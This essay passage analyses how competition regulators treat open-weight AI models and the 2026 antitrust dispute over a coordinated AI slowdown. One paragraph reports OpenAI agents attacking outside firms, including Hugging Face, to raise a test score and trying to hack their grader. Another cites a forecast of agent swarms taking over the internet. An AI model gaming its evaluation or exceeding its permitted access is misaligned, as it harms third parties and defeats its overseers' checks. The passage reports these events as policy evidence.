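The FTC ended its inquiry into AI partnerships in January 2025 with a staff report on three deals, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. According to public sources, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively. In return, the cloud companies received large ownership stakes and some revenue-sharing rights. Some also gained exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending".

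These deals affect the incentives of companies that sell access to open models, though none of the deals was about open weights. A cloud company that owns part of a closed developer has a reason to promote that developer's models over an open one on the same platform. The staff were concerned instead that the deals might limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change clouds, and give the investors confidential information that competitors lacked. They did not assess whether any company had broken the law.

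Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Ferguson argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the FTC had to prevent large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. Ferguson became chair three days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

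The CMA looked at Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, an open-weight developer. The deal, announced in February 2024, included offering the new Mistral Large model on Microsoft's cloud. Mistral turned to paid licences at the same time, so it was reasonable to ask whether a large company was drawing an open developer into its own business. In May 2024 the CMA decided that it could not review the deal as a merger because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral.

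That decision settled who controlled Mistral but left open whether the partnership was good for competition. A month earlier, the CMA had written that some arrangements might cause problems even if they fell outside the merger rules. That concern seems to have been misplaced in this case, since Mistral went back to publishing its main models and trained Large 4 in its own European data centres.

The CMA has since turned to markets related to the models. Its cloud investigation ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that it use its digital markets powers to investigate Amazon and Microsoft. In September 2026 it proposed putting AI assistants on Google's choice screens, which addresses the second of its key risks, that people will use whichever assistant comes with the products they already have.

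## Misuse, catastrophic risk and the limits of the competition argument

Khan's third warning, after sudden closure and restrictive licences, was that criminals would use open models. For example, she said fraudsters were already cloning people's voices, and people were already making sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. FTC staff had given spam and scams as examples two weeks earlier.

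The CMA also treated misuse mainly as a consumer problem. In its 2023 report, it warned of false information and AI-enabled fraud but left safety and security to the government and other regulators.

Neither agency assessed catastrophic harm, such as the use of an open model to make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyber attack, so neither can be cited as having found open release safe. This was a reasonable division of labour, since competition regulators have no special knowledge of pathogens. The British government gave testing for such risks to its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, and NTIA studied the question for open models in the US.

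### From market concentration to acceptable risk

Some supporters of open models build a longer argument on the agencies' case:

- (a) Open weights reduce market concentration.
- (b) Less market concentration means less concentration of power in general, including political and military power.
- (c) This gain outweighs the risk that open release adds.

Two days before Khan's speech, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open models would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies and help society use AI more safely. The FTC and the CMA argued only for the first of these claims, which has some support in the market data of 2026.

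Step (b) can fail in a market with many sellers of AI products but few developers of the most capable models. Suppose 1,000 firms each have 0.1% of product sales, while three developers of equal size make all the most capable models. Competition agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. The product market scores 10 (1,000 × 0.1²) and the market for the most capable models scores about 3,333 (3 × 33.3²). The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Open weights could have allowed the 1,000 firms to enter the product market without adding a fourth developer of the most capable models.

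Those three developers' wider power depends on what they can do with models that nobody else has yet. A four-month lead may matter little to a seller of office software but far more to an intelligence agency searching for flaws in other countries' systems, or to a developer that uses its best model to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If so, a four-month lead could mean a growing gap in ability.

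A state that controls the computing power is a harder case for (b). Suppose prices are low and every developer publishes its weights, but the government decides who gets chips. A company with the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs can run one copy, while a government with 640,000 can run 10,000 copies and use them for surveillance or weapons design. The market for models would look competitive, but the government would still hold most of the power.

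Step (b) is partly right, though. A company that sells access through an API can refuse to serve a journalist or an opposition party, perhaps under pressure from a government. It can't cut off someone who already has the weights and a machine to run them. Open weights do more to spread the power to decide who may use AI than the power that comes from using it on a huge scale.

### Marginal risk

Step (c) depends on marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models and other existing tools already pose. Suppose 10 cyber attacks of a certain kind succeed each year and an open model raises the number to 12, a marginal risk of two attacks a year. If defenders use the same model to stop three attacks a year, the total falls to nine and the release has reduced risk overall.

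The measure can mislead when developers release one model after another. If there are 10 attacks to start with and each of five models adds two, the total doubles to 20, even though no single release looks very dangerous compared with the last. A fair assessment needs to include the combined effect of the releases as well as the effect of the latest one.

In July 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government could then restrict the release of certain models' weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving filters for fraudulent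 emails. NTIA also thought an early ban would make the risks harder to study.

Choosing the thresholds is difficult because a model's size is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. NTIA pointed out that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters, and a personal computer can produce a deepfake video.

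NTIA wanted the government to watch closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, because a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The runway is now about four months, which is too short for most legislatures to act, and probably for many agencies. In 2024 NTIA admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

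NTIA also warned that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement. That problem is more serious now that Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, because DeepSeek could keep publishing weights even if an American ban stopped Meta from doing so.

### What open models may add in 2026

NTIA's method gives a rough idea of the biological risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so the best open models have probably passed Opus 4 in general ability, and people can probably download models that raise the same doubt. This doesn't show that the models would help in a real attack, which also requires materials and laboratory skill. Developers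 may also have left dangerous biological data out of the training.

The evidence on cyber skills is more direct. Mistral published security test results with Large 4's weights, and two open models scored above 50%. Attackers and defenders both need these skills, so the scores show that open models are useful in this field but not which side gains more.

In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right and open models stay four months behind closed ones, they could have the same ability between July 2027 and January 2028. He runs a company that sells closed models, and his forecast is much more speculative than a test score. But a government that waits for evidence of attacks by open models could not withdraw the models responsible.

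The strongest argument against open release is that a developer who misjudges a model can't correct the mistake. The developer of a closed model can block a customer's account, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer usually can't see what they do next.

However, keeping weights secret doesn't remove the danger. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei said the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, and that less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented any of this, because the agents were running inside the companies that developed them.

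Outside researchers can study an open model closely without the developer's permission, which may help them find such problems earlier. A hospital can use an open model to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to another company. In the post that Jung quoted, FTC staff similarly argued that models running on people's own devices could improve "privacy, security, and auditability".

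The case for openness is probably stronger for cyber risks than for biological ones. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, so defenders benefit quickly from good models. Protecting people from a new pathogen may require a vaccine that takes months to develop, make and distribute, even if defenders have the same model as the attacker.

### SB 1047 and existing law

When Khan spoke at Y Combinator in July 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Y Combinator had opposed the bill. Khan praised Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, as a "fierce advocate for little tech companies" but did not mention the bill. Her speech helped the case for open models when this was useful to the bill's opponents, but it did not commit the FTC to opposing the bill.

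The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Jung told the FTC that the bill would create a state agency to license open-weight models and would severely punish even well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models others misused. Jung overstated the threat to start-ups, since few of them spend $100 million on training. The legislature also dropped the new agency before passing the bill. The concern about liability was more reasonable, since a developer can't control what others do with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it didn't cover smaller models that might also be dangerous.

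The FTC's existing consumer protection powers, which Jung preferred, suit cases of fraud, where the agency can sue the company that deceived people without the law treating every developer as a suspect. They are much less useful against someone planning a biological attack, because the threat of a consumer protection case is unlikely to deter the attacker and suing afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

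Khan has taken a similar view of existing law since leaving the FTC. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reported that she thought it already applied to AI companies and their chief executives. One example of such law was a 1934 Supreme Court decision against a "race to the bottom". This was probably *FTC v. Keppel*, in which a company sold sweets to children through a kind of lottery and so put pressure on more scrupulous competitors to do the same. The FTC might apply the same reasoning to an AI company that wins customers by neglecting safety.

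Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, objected that this kind of enforcement comes after the harm. Hovenkamp argued that if it were enough, there would be little need for the many organisations that set safety standards for buildings and medical devices in advance. By October Khan was also asking Congress to help regulate AI. She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

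### The 2026 dispute over antitrust exemptions

Competition law became central to the safety debate in 2026, when AI companies asked for permission to slow down together. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

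Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company to check its safety practices, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models behave more reliably. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Amodei said some of the coordination between companies would need government support because it was "legally challenging".

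A prisoner's dilemma explains why a company might want to slow down but not do it alone. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its competitor gains 4. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. A reliable agreement would solve the problem, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. A writer for Lawfare argued that uncertainty about the law was discouraging even useful cooperation on safety.

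Coordinating a slowdown in AI development carries a real legal risk. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described a suit that accused the four companies of doing so and said this could harm paying subscribers. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

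Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson thought these companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the administration's similar response to companies that had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

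Critics outside government also pointed to the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit from an agreement that preserved the current ranking. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

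These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show whether the danger is real. A slowdown could both make AI safer and protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors is some evidence of sincerity, although giving up a lead would be a much greater sacrifice.

The EU's top antitrust enforcer offered a different reason to protect competition, saying that it reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei (2026) partly agrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Competition can improve safety this way when employees or customers notice and care about safety. It works less well when the victims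 would be strangers, because a customer choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for protection against a biological attack by someone else.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains whether the department expects to challenge a plan. One expert doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that defense.

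Hovenkamp preferred a standard-setting body to a mere agreement among companies to slow down. He argued that companies that agreed on a pace would choose the most profitable one, whereas courts usually accept reasonable safety standards. But he also described how makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards vote to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. Closed AI developers could do something similar to open-weight models. A standard that required every developer to monitor its users, or to be able to shut a model down, would exclude downloadable weights almost automatically. There are good safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also remove competitors that help hold down prices.

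Open models also make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose the closed developers halved their pace while the open ones kept theirs. A four-month lead would disappear in eight months, because the closed models would make only four months of progress at the old rate while the open ones made eight. Open developers might not keep up that pace without closed models to learn from, but the closed companies would have a strong reason to abandon the agreement. In November Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. A law could bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but it would not reach Chinese ones.
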